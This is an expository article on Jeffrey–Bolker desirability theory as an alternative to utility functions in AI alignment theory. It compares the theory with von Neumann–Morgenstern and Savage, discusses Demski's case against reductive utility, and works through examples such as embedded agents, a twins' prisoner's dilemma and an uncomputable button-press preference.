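# Jeffrey–Bolker preferences as an alternative to utility functions in alignment theory

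## Two ways to describe what an agent wants

In decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty, a utility function assigns a number to every way the world could be. The higher the number, the more the agent wants that world. Many writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) assume that a rational agent has such a function, and reason from there about what a very capable AI would do. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework is another way to describe the same kind of agent. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set it out in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms in 1966 and 1967. In this framework, an agent attaches a degree of belief and a degree of desirability directly to propositions. A proposition is anything that can be true or false and that the agent can have an attitude to, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "I will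 take the job".

Abram Demski did the most to bring the Jeffrey–Bolker framework into alignment research, through his writing on the Alignment Forum. He argues that it lets an agent be fully rational without having a utility function over worlds. If he is right, anyone who argues from the premise that a superintelligent AI will maximise the expected value of some function of the state of the world needs to defend that premise.

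### Worlds, lotteries and expected utility

Suppose a publisher has just brought out a book and considers four possible outcomes. She assigns each outcome a credence (her subjective probability, written P) and a utility.

| Case | Credence | Utility | Credence × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit and a prize | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Profit, no prize | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Breaks even | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Loses money | 0.4 | −5 | −2.0 |

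For now, we can treat these four cases as worlds, meaning propositions so specific that each settles every other proposition the publisher might consider. The expected utility of her situation is the sum of the last column, −0.2. To find the expected utility of a less specific proposition, she adds the last-column entries for the worlds in which it is true and divides by their total credence. "The book makes a profit" is true in the top two rows, so its expected utility is (1.0 + 0.8) / 0.3 = 6. She starts with the utilities of the four worlds and uses them to calculate the expected utilities of less specific propositions.

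In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of where such utilities come from. Their agent ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a given probability for each. They assume that she can compare any two lotteries, that her ranking has no cycles, and that if she ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of the outer two is as good to her as the middle one. Their last and strongest assumption, independence, is that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after both have an equal share of the same third lottery mixed in. They proved that an agent who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, and that her ranking determines the function once a zero and a unit are chosen.

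In the publisher's case, we can set the utility of the prize at 10 and of a loss at −5. We then ask her what chance of the prize, with a loss otherwise, would be as good to her as a certain profit without a prize. If she names 0.6, the utility of the plain profit must be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. If she names one third when the sure thing is breaking even, the utility of breaking even must be 0. The questioner chooses these probabilities, regardless of what she believes about her book. She thinks it has a one in ten chance of the prize, but she must still have a view about a lottery that offers a six in ten chance. Leonard Savage's later theory derives the agent's probabilities from her preferences as well, but it similarly requires her to rank acts she could never perform.

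### Reductive utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern left open what an outcome is. Many people who apply their theorem to AI fill the gap with physics, and Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, named the result reductive utility. It has three tenets:

1. The worlds that a rational agent has beliefs about are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
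2. A utility function from worlds to real numbers represents the agent's preferences.
3. That utility function is computable.

The claim about physics rests on the idea that the universe consists of some basic stuff, such as particles, fields or strings, and that a full list of facts about this stuff fixes everything else. Demski allows some additions to this view, such as beliefs about where in the universe one is. But if utility is a function of such worlds, knowing all the physical facts leaves no uncertainty about how good a world is. And if the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, while its worlds contain only quarks, the utility function has to include detectors for beauty and consciousness that work on quarks.

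A world can be written as an endless string of yes-or-no answers to basic physical questions. A utility function is computable if some program can take that string and any margin of error, print a number within that margin of the true utility, and halt. A program that halts has read only finitely many answers, so the answers it did not read cannot move the utility outside that margin. Some simple-looking preferences break this condition, which is why Demski emphasized it.

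Demski admitted that he might be attacking a straw man, but Ben Pace, in a review below Demski's post, reported reading it with dread because he had held the view himself and had used it when he discussed Bayesian reasoning. Demski later conceded that he had put computability into the package because he wanted to argue several things at once, and that he had "set up a false dichotomy for illustration". One can give up physical worlds and keep a utility function over worlds of some other kind, or keep physical worlds and let the utility function be uncomputable, so a good argument against reductive utility is not by itself a good argument against utility functions.

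### Desirability without worlds

Jeffrey started from what the agent can think about. Take a set of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not": if the agent can entertain A and B, it can also entertain "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". Mathematicians call such a set a Boolean algebra. Remove the impossible proposition, which nobody could ever learn to be true. Every remaining proposition has a credence P and a desirability D, where D(A) is how good the agent would expect things to be if it learned that A is true. One rule, averaging, ties the two together. For incompatible A and B,

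D(A or B) = [P(A)D(A) + P(B)D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of "A or B" is the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

The publisher's numbers are the same under this description, but she does not derive them from more basic values. Her four cases generate fifteen propositions besides the impossible one, and she has an attitude to each. She would value the news of a profit at 6, a profit with a prize at 10, a profit without one at 4, and her situation as it stands at −0.2. These values have to be consistent with her probabilities. Her value for a profit should be the probability-weighted average of her values for a profit with and without a prize, and (0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) / 0.3 is 6. Her value for "no profit" has to be about −2.86, because 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−2.86) is about −0.2.

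Suppose she now values the news of a profit at 8 and her other desirabilities stay the same. Her desirabilities no longer fit her beliefs, and she could fix this either by valuing the prize more or by changing her beliefs. Because 8 lies two thirds of the way from 4 to 10, it is the right value for someone who thinks a profit with a prize is twice as likely as a profit without one. Attitudes to vaguer propositions therefore carry information about beliefs, and Bolker's proof uses this.

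She does not have to stop at four cases. She may split "profit and a prize" according to whether a film studio buys the rights, with credence 0.04 and desirability 16 if it does, and 0.06 and 6 if it does not. The average is (0.64 + 0.36) / 0.1 = 10, the same value as before. She can split each half again. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, makes the point with a refreshing swim with friends, which Savage had treated as a final consequence. The swimmer might get cramp, and might then drown. The value of the swim to someone therefore depends on how likely she thinks these things are, and not only on her tastes.

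The two descriptions are equivalent when the number of worlds is finite. Given a utility function and a positive credence for each world, each proposition's expected utility is its desirability, and these desirabilities obey averaging. Conversely, the desirabilities of the worlds are a utility function, and averaging makes every other desirability equal the expected utility. In the example of the publisher with four cases, there is therefore no reason to prefer either description. The descriptions differ when propositions can be split without end, because then there are no worlds to which a utility function can assign values, unless worlds can be rebuilt from propositions.

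A second difference is which mixtures the agent has to judge. In the example, a von Neumann–Morgenstern agent ranks every lottery between the prize and the loss, with values from −5 to 10. A Jeffrey–Bolker agent judges only one mixture of the two, the proposition "prize or loss", weighted by her own odds of one to four. Its desirability is (1.0 − 2.0) / 0.5 = −2. She does not have to evaluate, for example, a lottery that gives her the prize with probability 0.6.

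Desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and news can be welcome for reasons unrelated to the effects of your own action. Broome shows this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins. You each get 5 if you both act nice and 1 if you both act nasty. If only one of you acts nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that your twin will do as you do. Acting nice then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But whatever your twin does, you get more by acting nasty. Most decision theorists conclude that you should act nasty, and treat the example as an objection to choosing by desirability. Broome replies that the theory works as an account of value, even if it is flawed as an account of choice, because you would rightly be pleased to learn that you were going to act nice.

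Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, make a distinction that is more useful for AI. They treat Jeffrey–Bolker as a framework for representing beliefs and desires, and leave open which rule the agent uses to pick an act. One such rule, evidential decision theory, chooses the act with the highest desirability. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, can use the same propositions with some additions. Adopting the framework therefore doesn't commit us to an answer in the twins case.

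### What Bolker's axioms require

So far we have taken P and D as given. Bolker proved a representation theorem, which states that for any ranking of propositions that meets certain conditions, there are a P and D that would produce it. The conditions apply to both the ranking and the set of propositions being ranked.

The ranking must be an ordering, meaning that the agent can compare any two propositions and its preferences never form a cycle. It must satisfy a version of averaging that doesn't use numbers. If A and B are incompatible and A ranks higher, "A or B" ranks strictly between them, and if they rank equally, "A or B" ranks equally with both. The ranking must also be continuous, with no sudden jumps. If a sequence of propositions, each implying the next, converges to A, then any proposition ranked above A must also rank above every member of the sequence from some point on, and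 likewise for any proposition ranked below A.

The remaining condition on the ranking, impartiality, concerns a test of whether an agent thinks two equally ranked propositions are equally probable. Suppose she values A and B at 4 and values a third proposition C, which has credence 0.1 and is incompatible with both, at 10. If A and B each have credence 0.2, "A or C" and "B or C" both have value 6. If B instead has credence 0.4, "B or C" has value only 5.2, because C accounts for a smaller share of its probability. So if she ranks "A or C" level with "B or C", she thinks A and B are equally probable. Bolker requires the test to give the same answer for every C that is incompatible with A and B and does not rank level with them.

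Impartiality is the axiom most open to complaint. Broome points out that explaining it requires assuming the expected-utility reasoning it should help to prove, though he adds that one of Savage's postulates has the same defect. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, the notes for a talk in Jeffrey's honour, called his own axiom a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". He also worked out that a ranking that satisfies betweenness but not impartiality still has a numerical description, but one that needs a separate measure over propositions for each level of desirability. D(A) is the level at which the measure of A crosses zero. A single P works at every level exactly when impartiality holds, so betweenness alone does not give an agent ordinary probabilities.

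The stock of propositions must be complete and atomless. Complete means that for any collection of incompatible propositions, even an infinite one, the stock includes the proposition that one of them is true. Atomless means that any possible proposition can be split into more specific possible ones. The standard example is a dart that lands somewhere on a line from 0 to 1. Each proposition is that the dart lands in some stretch or combination of stretches, and two propositions count as the same if they differ by a set of zero length. Every stretch contains a shorter one, and landing on a single point doesn't count as a possible proposition because a point has no length, so no proposition is specific enough to be a world.

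Jeffrey's followers often say that these axioms demand less than their rivals do. They have a case where preferences are concerned. Broome judges averaging much weaker than independence, since it applies only to mixtures weighted by the agent's own probabilities. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, reply that the theory instead demands more of the set of propositions the agent ranks. Few real decision problems come with a complete atomless algebra, and the publisher's four cases do not. Later authors proved from similar axioms that P and D exist for finite sets of propositions, but did not show how far the ranking determines them. Averaging also rules out credence zero. If B had credence zero, adding it to A could not change A's desirability, but the axiom requires a change whenever A and B rank differently. Bolker advised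 leaving such propositions out. Mongin and Baccelli answer that game theory needs them, and so does any account of an agent, such as an AI that learns, that acts over time and may meet something it had ruled out.

Even when all the axioms hold, the ranking does not fully determine the agent's credences, because several pairs of P and D generally fit it equally well.

### From Jeffrey's book to the Alignment Forum

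Jeffrey published *The Logic of Decision* in 1965 and revised it in 1983. Bolker's theorem appeared in a mathematics journal in 1966, and he explained it to philosophers the following year. Philosophers took to the theory more than economists did. Mongin and Baccelli attribute this largely to its treatment of acts, states and consequences as propositions, which doesn't help theorists who want to keep the three apart. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, treats the same feature as an advantage. He adds structure to Jeffrey's propositions and derives von Neumann's and Savage's theories as special cases, which hold only under extra assumptions about what the agent chooses between. Mongin and Baccelli doubt that the derivation succeeds, because the ranking determines P and D less precisely than those theories need.

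The idea reached alignment research gradually. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov observed that one can blend probability and utility in different proportions without changing any preference. Demski gave the observation a geometric form in 2018, crediting Scott Garrabrant with the idea and Jeffrey and Bolker with having had it first. In 2020 he posted an argument against reductive utility, which he called orthodox because it stays within Bayesian decision theory. He later remarked that the post mostly passed on insights Jeffrey had had decades earlier. Daniel Herrmann wrote a dissertation, *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, in 2023. In February 2025 he, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein argued on the Alignment Forum for Jeffrey–Bolker over Savage because an agent is part of the world it reasons about.

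A commenter on that post asked why anyone needs Bolker's theorem. Representation theorems appeal to economists, who tend to treat preferences as more basic than beliefs and desires, but the mathematics does not settle which comes first. One could instead simply add the averaging equation to the usual axioms of probability. The commenter would also assign desirability zero to any proposition certain to be true, so that desirability measures how much better or worse a piece of news is than no news. Useful formulas follow, such as D(not A) = −D(A) × P(A) / P(not A). Shifting the publisher's numbers up by 0.2 to fit this convention makes the news of a profit worth 6.2 and the news of no profit worth −6.2 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about −2.66.

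The proposal is attractive because it drops impartiality, continuity, and the infinite stock of propositions, which are the conditions hardest to defend. It works for four cases as well as for a continuum. But it gives up the argument that an agent with sensible preferences must fit this description, since it assumes the numbers that Bolker set out to derive. Mongin and Baccelli object to a similar shortcut in Bradley's work. A claim in terms of P and D may hold for one pair and fail for another that fits the same preferences, and only a theorem about the preferences can show whether this happens. The loss is small for someone who designs a system and writes its credences and desirabilities into it, but someone who can observe only the system's choices needs the theorem, or a substitute, before talk of the system's credences has a definite meaning.

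## Ranking acts the agent knows it cannot perform

Under Bolker's theorem, several pairs of credences and desirabilities fit the same choices. In 1954 Leonard Savage published a theorem showing that if an agent's preferences obey his axioms, exactly one credence function P fits them, along with a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. His theory remains the standard one in economics. To get this uniqueness, he had to assume that the agent has a great many preferences, including preferences between acts that nobody could perform.

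### Every function from states to consequences

Savage distinguished states, consequences, and acts. States are ways the world might be that the agent cannot influence, and the agent has credences about them. Consequences are what the agent cares about, and the agent assigns utilities to them. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. Its value is the sum, over all states, of the agent's credence in the state times the utility of the act's consequence in that state.

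His own example was a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

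The cook can do three things, but the six consequences in the table can be assigned to the two states in 6 × 6 = 36 ways. Savage's theory requires her to rank all 36. One of them gives her a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and no omelette if it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* has a similar example, an act that gives a walker a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Herrmann points out that with ten states and ten consequences, there are 10¹⁰ acts.

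Savage could not drop the strange acts, because he used them to measure belief. To find out whether an agent thinks event E more probable than event F, he compares two acts. The first brings the better of two consequences if E happens and the worse one if it does not, and the second does the same with F. If the agent prefers the first act, it thinks E more probable. For this to work with any pair of events, the agent must have preferences about acts that attach any consequence to any event, however unrelated the two are.

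In Savage's theory, an agent that can think about rain, nuclear war and an alien attack has to rank the act "if it rains, a nuclear war occurs; if not, aliens attack". Richard Jeffrey raised the same basic problem for Frank Ramsey's earlier theory, which measures belief in much the same way. His example, which Herrmann quotes, was a gamble that brings thermonuclear war next week if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails. Anyone who took the offer seriously would have to believe alarming things about the person making it and change their mind about what causes wars and weather, so the gamble would alter the credences it was meant to measure. A defender of Savage can answer that the agent only has to suppose that the coin has these effects, as a reader of fiction does. This answer works for coins and small prizes, but it is less clear that an agent has any settled preference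 about a world in which coins start wars.

Removing these acts also changes which preferences count as consistent. Herrmann adds a third prospect, a parcel containing a billion Canadian dollars, which he prefers to fine weather. Under Savage's axioms he must prefer "war on heads, the money on tails" to "war on heads, fine weather on tails". In Jeffrey's theory he compares the propositions "war or the money" and "war or fine weather", and he prefers "war or fine weather".

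To see why, suppose the three prospects are incompatible, and that war has credence 0.01 and desirability −1,000, fine weather has credence 0.3 and desirability 1, and the money has credence one in a million and desirability 100. "War or fine weather" then has desirability (−10 + 0.3) / 0.31, or about −31. "War or the money" has desirability of about −1,000, because an agent who learned that one of the two would happen would be nearly certain it was war. The coin made war equally likely in both gambles, but the probability of war given each disjunction depends on the agent's credences in the disjuncts.

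### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* generalizes Jeffrey's complaint into an argument about agents that are part of the world they model. It proposes two conditions on any description of such an agent. Richness requires the description to include every proposition the agent can entertain, including ones about itself, such as "I will pick up the pen". Austerity requires it to leave out whatever the agent is certain cannot happen. Both conditions concern the agent's own view of the world, so an agent that believes in angels may have angels in its model.

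Herrmann connects the two conditions to what Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call embedded agency. Much of AI theory treats an agent as a device that receives inputs from an environment and sends outputs to it, and such a device can act intelligently without a model of itself. A real AI system runs on hardware inside its environment, and other parts of that environment may predict it or change it. A theory for such a system should let it think about itself as part of the world.

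Savage's theory fails on both counts. The agent has credences about states, but its acts are not states, so it cannot have a credence that it will throw the egg away. And it has to rank billions of acts that it considers impossible. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, "I throw the egg away" is a proposition like any other, with a credence and a desirability. The agent combines propositions only with "and", "or" and "not", so it never has to judge a causal link that it does not believe in. Every proposition in its stock has a credence above zero, which allows us to write desirability as a fraction:

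D(A) = v(A) / P(A).

Here v(A) is the credence-weighted value that A contributes to the whole. In the publisher example, the two profitable outcomes contribute 1.0 and 0.8, so v("the book makes a profit") is 1.8. Dividing by the credence of 0.3 gives a desirability of 6.

The advantage over Savage is that the agent ranks only propositions it thinks could be true. The number of these propositions depends on its beliefs and can be larger than the number of Savage acts. With ten states and ten consequences, there are ten billion Savage acts. If the agent thinks that all hundred combinations of a state and a consequence are possible, it can form 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 propositions from them, about 10³⁰. If it thinks that only twelve are possible, it can form 4,095.

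The claim that Jeffrey–Bolker satisfies richness also needs qualifying, and Herrmann says only that it comes close. Jeffrey's agent has credences about its acts, but the theory does not explain how the agent works out which propositions it can make true. The list of options comes from outside the theory, as it does in Savage's.

### One framework, several decision rules

Including an agent's acts among its propositions does not by itself commit us to the evidential rule, under which the agent should choose the act with the highest desirability.

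In the twins case, the evidential rule made acting nice worth 4.5 and acting nasty worth 1.6, because you were 90 per cent sure that your twin would do what you do. Suppose that before deciding you also think each of you is as likely to act nice as nasty. The causal rule uses the same payoffs, but it applies this even credence about your twin to both of your possible acts, because you cannot influence what your twin does. Acting nice is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and acting nasty is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.

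Both calculations use the desirabilities of the same four propositions, such as "I act nice and my twin acts nasty". The causal rule also needs a judgement about which propositions the agent's act can influence. P and D do not include this judgement, so causal decision theorists add it.

### Can Savage's theory be stretched?

A reader commented on the post that richness is possible in Savage's theory too. An "act" can be anything the agent ranks, and a "state" can be anything that, together with an act, settles the consequence. Neither word needs its everyday meaning, so a state could include facts about the agent.

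Enlarging the set of states to achieve richness is harder if the states include the agent's choice, because it gives the agent more impossible things to rank. Suppose one of the cook's states is "the egg is good and I throw it away". An act is a function on all the states, so breaking the egg into the bowl must assign a consequence even to this state, in which she does not break the egg.

Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, avoid this by fixing the act first. In their example, Eve has already chosen a journal for her paper. Each state settles whether the journal accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revision, and may also settle which editor handles it. Eve can find it good news that Alice rather than Bob is the editor, if she thinks Alice is more likely to accept. Samet and Schmeidler prove that if Eve's ranking of such news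 obeys seven axioms, some probability and utility represent it. Two of the axioms closely resemble averaging and impartiality. This extension of Savage's theory therefore looks a lot like Jeffrey's, but it still has final consequences. Acceptance is a consequence for Eve if no further detail about the acceptance would make the news better or worse.

For a single act, Samet and Schmeidler find that several probability functions may fit Eve's ranking. They recover a unique one by considering a large family of acts and requiring her rankings to agree across them. A theory that gives up this large family must therefore obtain unique credences another way or do without them.

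One can also try to weaken Savage's requirement that there be a constant act for every consequence, such as an act that guarantees a wet stroll in any weather. Gaifman and Liu, in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, prove that two constant acts of unequal value are enough, provided that one assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This removes much of the theory's absurdity. But measuring belief still relies on acts that bring one consequence if an event happens and another if it does not, so the agent still has to consider stakes that depend on events the questioner chooses.

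Savage meant his theory for "small worlds", limited problems such as the cook's. An agent that uses many small worlds needs some way to keep them consistent when one problem turns out to be part of another. Jeffrey's theory does this by requiring the value of a coarse proposition to be the probability-weighted average of the values of the finer propositions that make it up.

The same reader asked whether Jeffrey–Bolker is the more modest theory, since the agent has to report its attitudes to a much more structured and theory-laden set of objects. The objection has some force, because Bolker's theorem requires a complete atomless algebra. But Savage's full theorem also needs a rich structure. One of his axioms requires that the states can be divided into events as improbable as one likes, which takes infinitely many states. Jeffrey–Bolker doesn't require the agent to take seriously things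 it believes are impossible, and for an agent reasoning about itself, that requirement is more damaging than the need for a rich structure.

### What austerity rules out

Another reader thought austerity was hard to reconcile with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had gone differently. An agent that drops whatever it is certain did not happen seems unable to think "I should have chosen the other one". Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein regard this as a strength of the condition. In their example, someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one holding 100 dollars and the other nothing, and learns after each choice what both rooms held. When she says "I should have gone into room B", the useful part of her thought is a prediction about the next pair of rooms. They accept that not every counterfactual can be restated as a prediction.

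Two puzzles from decision theory are hard to translate into Jeffrey–Bolker terms. In the first, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a glass box only if it expects that the agent, on seeing the money, will take that box and leave a second box containing 1,000 dollars. An agent that sees the million is certain it is there, and assigns no probability to losing money by taking both boxes, so it would take both. The predictor expects this and leaves the glass box empty, so the agent gets 1,000 dollars.

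In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for 100 dollars, and on heads it pays you 10,000 dollars if it predicted you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars. Once you know the coin landed tails, you can no longer win the 10,000 dollars, so paying just loses you 100 dollars.

The reader asked whether an austere agent would do badly the first time and then learn to become the kind of agent that does well in later rounds. The forward-looking answer supports this, but it gives no reason to pay if there will be only one toss. Many decision theorists think refusing is correct. Others favour an updateless rule, which picks the policy that looked best before the evidence came in. One can state this rule in terms of propositions, but only by using the earlier credences, under which heads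 was still possible, and strict austerity forbids that. So the framework is neutral between decision rules only if one does not apply austerity strictly. Some versions of causal decision theory also conflict with strict austerity, as Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein acknowledge.

### Credences about today

Richness raises a different difficulty, because some of the propositions an agent can entertain may not have sensible credences. A commenter proposed this experiment. On each of seven days, a participant wakes up and picks one of two envelopes, one of which contains 100 dollars. On the first day, the money is in a random envelope. On every later day, the experimenter puts it in the envelope that the participant did not pick the day before. The participant forgets each choice and cannot randomise, so she picks the same envelope every day.

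If she thinks the money is equally likely to be in either envelope today, she expects to win 50 dollars a day, or 350 in total, but she can win only on the first day. If she instead gives envelope 1 a one-in-seven chance, she will choose envelope 2 every day, though the money will be in envelope 1 on at least six of the seven days. The commenter concluded that "today the money is in envelope 1" is not a proposition, because it can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday of the same experiment.

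Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein replied that richness only requires the model to include the credences an agent forms, and does not guarantee that they are accurate. They agreed that "today" needs a precise meaning, and pointed to existing ways to define it, such as possible worlds with a marked time and person. They also conceded that in some cases no stable credence may exist.

The envelopes are probably not such a case. The argument assumes that the money's location is independent of what the participant does, and an agent with credences about her own acts need not assume that. If she takes envelope 1 today, she takes it every day, so the money is in it only if today is the first day and chance put it there. This has probability 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, and the same holds for envelope 2. Each choice is therefore worth about 7.14 dollars a day, or 50 dollars over the week, which is what she will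 win on average. She can still think the money is equally likely to be in either envelope, as long as she also has these conditional credences. The calculation requires a credence of 1/7 that today is the first day, however, and the commenter rejects credences of that kind. Philosophers have the same disagreement about Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once or twice without remembering any earlier waking, and Jeffrey–Bolker does not resolve it.

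### Five dollars or ten

Combining the two conditions creates a harder problem. Richness gives the agent credences about its own acts, and austerity removes anything with credence zero, including any act the agent is certain it will not do.

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. If its credence that it will take the ten is 0.5, then v is 5 and D is 5 / 0.5 = 10. If its credence is one in a million, v is 0.00001 and D is still 10. The probability of the act cancels out, so the agent prefers the ten however unlikely it thinks that choice is. But if some reasoning, good or bad, has made it certain that it will take the five, then P and v for taking the ten are both zero, and D is 0 / 0, which is undefined. If the agent picks the best of the options that have a desirability, it takes the five. Its prediction comes true, and nothing it observes will reveal the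 mistake.

It cannot fill the gap with the "if … then" of elementary logic. On that reading, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and "if I take the ten, I get a million" are both true because the agent does not take the ten.

Some philosophers avoid the problem by denying that agents have credences about the acts they are choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn argued that such credences play no role in a decision, and the cancellation above supports this for every credence except zero. He also argued that bets cannot reveal them. If someone offers to pay you 20 dollars if you take the five, you will accept and take the five, whatever you had expected to do. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reply that the offer is a bad way to measure the credence because it changes the credence, much as Jeffrey said of the coin and the war. Isaac Levi argued that an agent sure of its own rationality must give credence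 zero to every option but the best, so the instruction to choose the best option would rule nothing out. Leaving acts out of the model solves these problems but sacrifices richness.

Others keep the credences and say that an act with credence zero can still be an option. Hájek says that even if you are certain that you will choose the red wine, you are able to choose the white. James Joyce argues that an agent controls its evidence about its acts, because if it changed its mind, the evidence that it would not do the act would disappear. But to say what the ten-dollar note would bring, Joyce needs facts about causes that hold even when the agent is certain that the cause will not occur. Herrmann objects that this breaks austerity, because it adds something to the model that makes no difference to what the agent expects to happen.

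His own answer starts from the fact that deliberation takes time. An agent that is still deliberating may learn something that changes its mind, so it is not certain what it will do. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the ten is counterfeit and worthless. If it is, a clerk who knows will warn the agent half the time, and the agent will take the five only if warned. The agent then has credence 0.05 that it will take the five and 0.95 that it will take the ten. Both acts have well-defined desirabilities, 5 for taking the five and 9 / 0.95, or about 9.47, for taking the ten.

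Herrmann turns this into a test for whether an agent regards a choice as under its control. In the simplest case, for each option there must be something the agent might learn that would make that option the best and make the agent certain to take it. He accepts the consequence that once the agent has learned everything it will learn, its credence in one option is 1 and there is no further moment at which it could have chosen otherwise.

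The test implies that an agent wrongly certain it will take the five has no choice to make. That may be accurate, but it does not help a designer who wants the agent to take the ten. One remedy is to have the agent act at random on rare occasions, so that no option ever has credence zero. The ten-dollar note then has desirability 10 again. The remedy is less reliable when the result depends on why the agent acted. If you are bound to act nasty towards your twin except when a random device intervenes, you act nice only by accident, and your twin is still 90 per cent likely to do what you would otherwise have done. The agent needs the desirability of acting nice deliberately, which is 4.5, but it calculates the desirability of doing so by accident, which is only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

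## The button that may never be pressed

Abram Demski's main example against computable utility functions is a version of the procrastination paradox, in which an agent that can always leave a task until tomorrow may never do it. In Demski's example, the agent can press a button on any day, with no deadline. Pressing it is worth 10, whichever day the agent does it, and never pressing it is worth −10.

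The preference is easy to state, but no program can compute the corresponding utility from a complete history of the world, so under reductive utility no rational agent could have that preference.

### Why no program can compute the utility

A history can be written as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day. An agent that presses on the third day produces 00100…, and one that never presses produces endless zeros. If some program could compute the utility of any such string to within 1, then given the endless zeros it would have to print a number between −11 and −9 after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. Given a thousand zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and print the same number, but the right answer is 10. The argument works however many digits the program reads.

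Mathematicians call a utility function continuous if histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Any utility function that a program can compute is continuous. If an agent has finitely many options each day and a continuous utility function, some policy is best. Without continuity there may be no best policy. If pressing on day n were worth 10 − 1/n, for example, waiting another day to press would always be better, but never pressing would be worst of all. A supporter of reductive utility can therefore welcome the ban on discontinuous preferences, as Demski acknowledges. He allows them because he doesn't want a theory of rationality to exclude preferences that people might have.

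The usual argument for computability is that an agent can't use a utility function it can't calculate. One of Demski's readers replied that people rarely choose by calculating utilities. A general, for example, can see that a manoeuvre makes victory more likely without calculating the probability. Demski thought the argument still had some force. A program that plays Go also judges unfinished games by rough estimates, but it learns those estimates from finished games, which it can score exactly. An agent can't get such feedback about the button's worst outcome, because there is no day on which anyone could record the −10.

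### Desirabilities that are easy to compute

An agent that attaches desirability to propositions doesn't need to read the whole string. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski gives the agent a credence of 1/2 that it will never press the button and 2^−(n+1) that it will first press it on day n. The credence is therefore 1/4 for the first day and 1/8 for the second, and the credences for all the days sum to 1/2.

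After n days without a press, the credence left is 2^−(n+1) for a later press and 1/2 for no press at all. Dividing the first by their sum gives a credence of 1/(1 + 2ⁿ) in an eventual press. The agent multiplies this credence by 10 and the remaining credence by −10, then adds the results.

| Days without a press | Credence in an eventual press | Desirability of its situation | Desirability of waiting one more day |
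|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −3.3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 | −6 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 | −7.8 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 | −8.8 |

Pressing now is worth 10, so this agent presses on the first day. The numbers satisfy averaging, with 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × (−3.3) ≈ 0 before the first day. The agent treats "I never press the button" as a single proposition with its own credence and desirability, and it needs only a little arithmetic each day to update both.

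One critic argued that the utility was uncomputable only because Demski had chosen a bad description of the world. If the agent cares only about whether it ever presses the button, there could be just two worlds, "press" and "no press", and a program could tell them apart immediately. Demski replied that the agent observes only whether it presses on a given day, so its model has to include these daily facts. He also considered adding a digit to the front of the string that is 1 if the button is ever pressed, so that a program could read the utility from that digit. But this notation also allows a 1 followed by endless zeros, which describes no possible history because it would mean that the button is pressed at some point but not on any day.

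### A random program at the button

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reviewed Demski's post and asked how often this would work. Demski had chosen credences that follow a convenient formula. In her counterexample, a device writes a random computer program by flipping a fair coin for each digit, runs it, and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps.

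The agent can still compute its credence that the button will be pressed on any particular day. A program can read at most n digits in n steps, so the agent can try all 2ⁿ sequences of n coin flips and count those that halt on time. But its credence that the button will ever be pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, Ω. Each halting program of k digits adds 2^−k to Ω. The total can't exceed 1, because no complete program in the computer's language is the beginning of another.

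No program can compute Ω to any precision we like. Suppose we knew its first 20 binary digits. We could run all programs side by side, adding 2^−k to a running total whenever a program of length k halts, and wait until the total reached the number given by those 20 digits. After that, no other program of 20 digits or fewer could halt, because it would add at least 2^−20 and push the total above Ω. The 20 digits would therefore tell us which of these programs halt. A program that computed Ω to any precision would tell us which programs of every length halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

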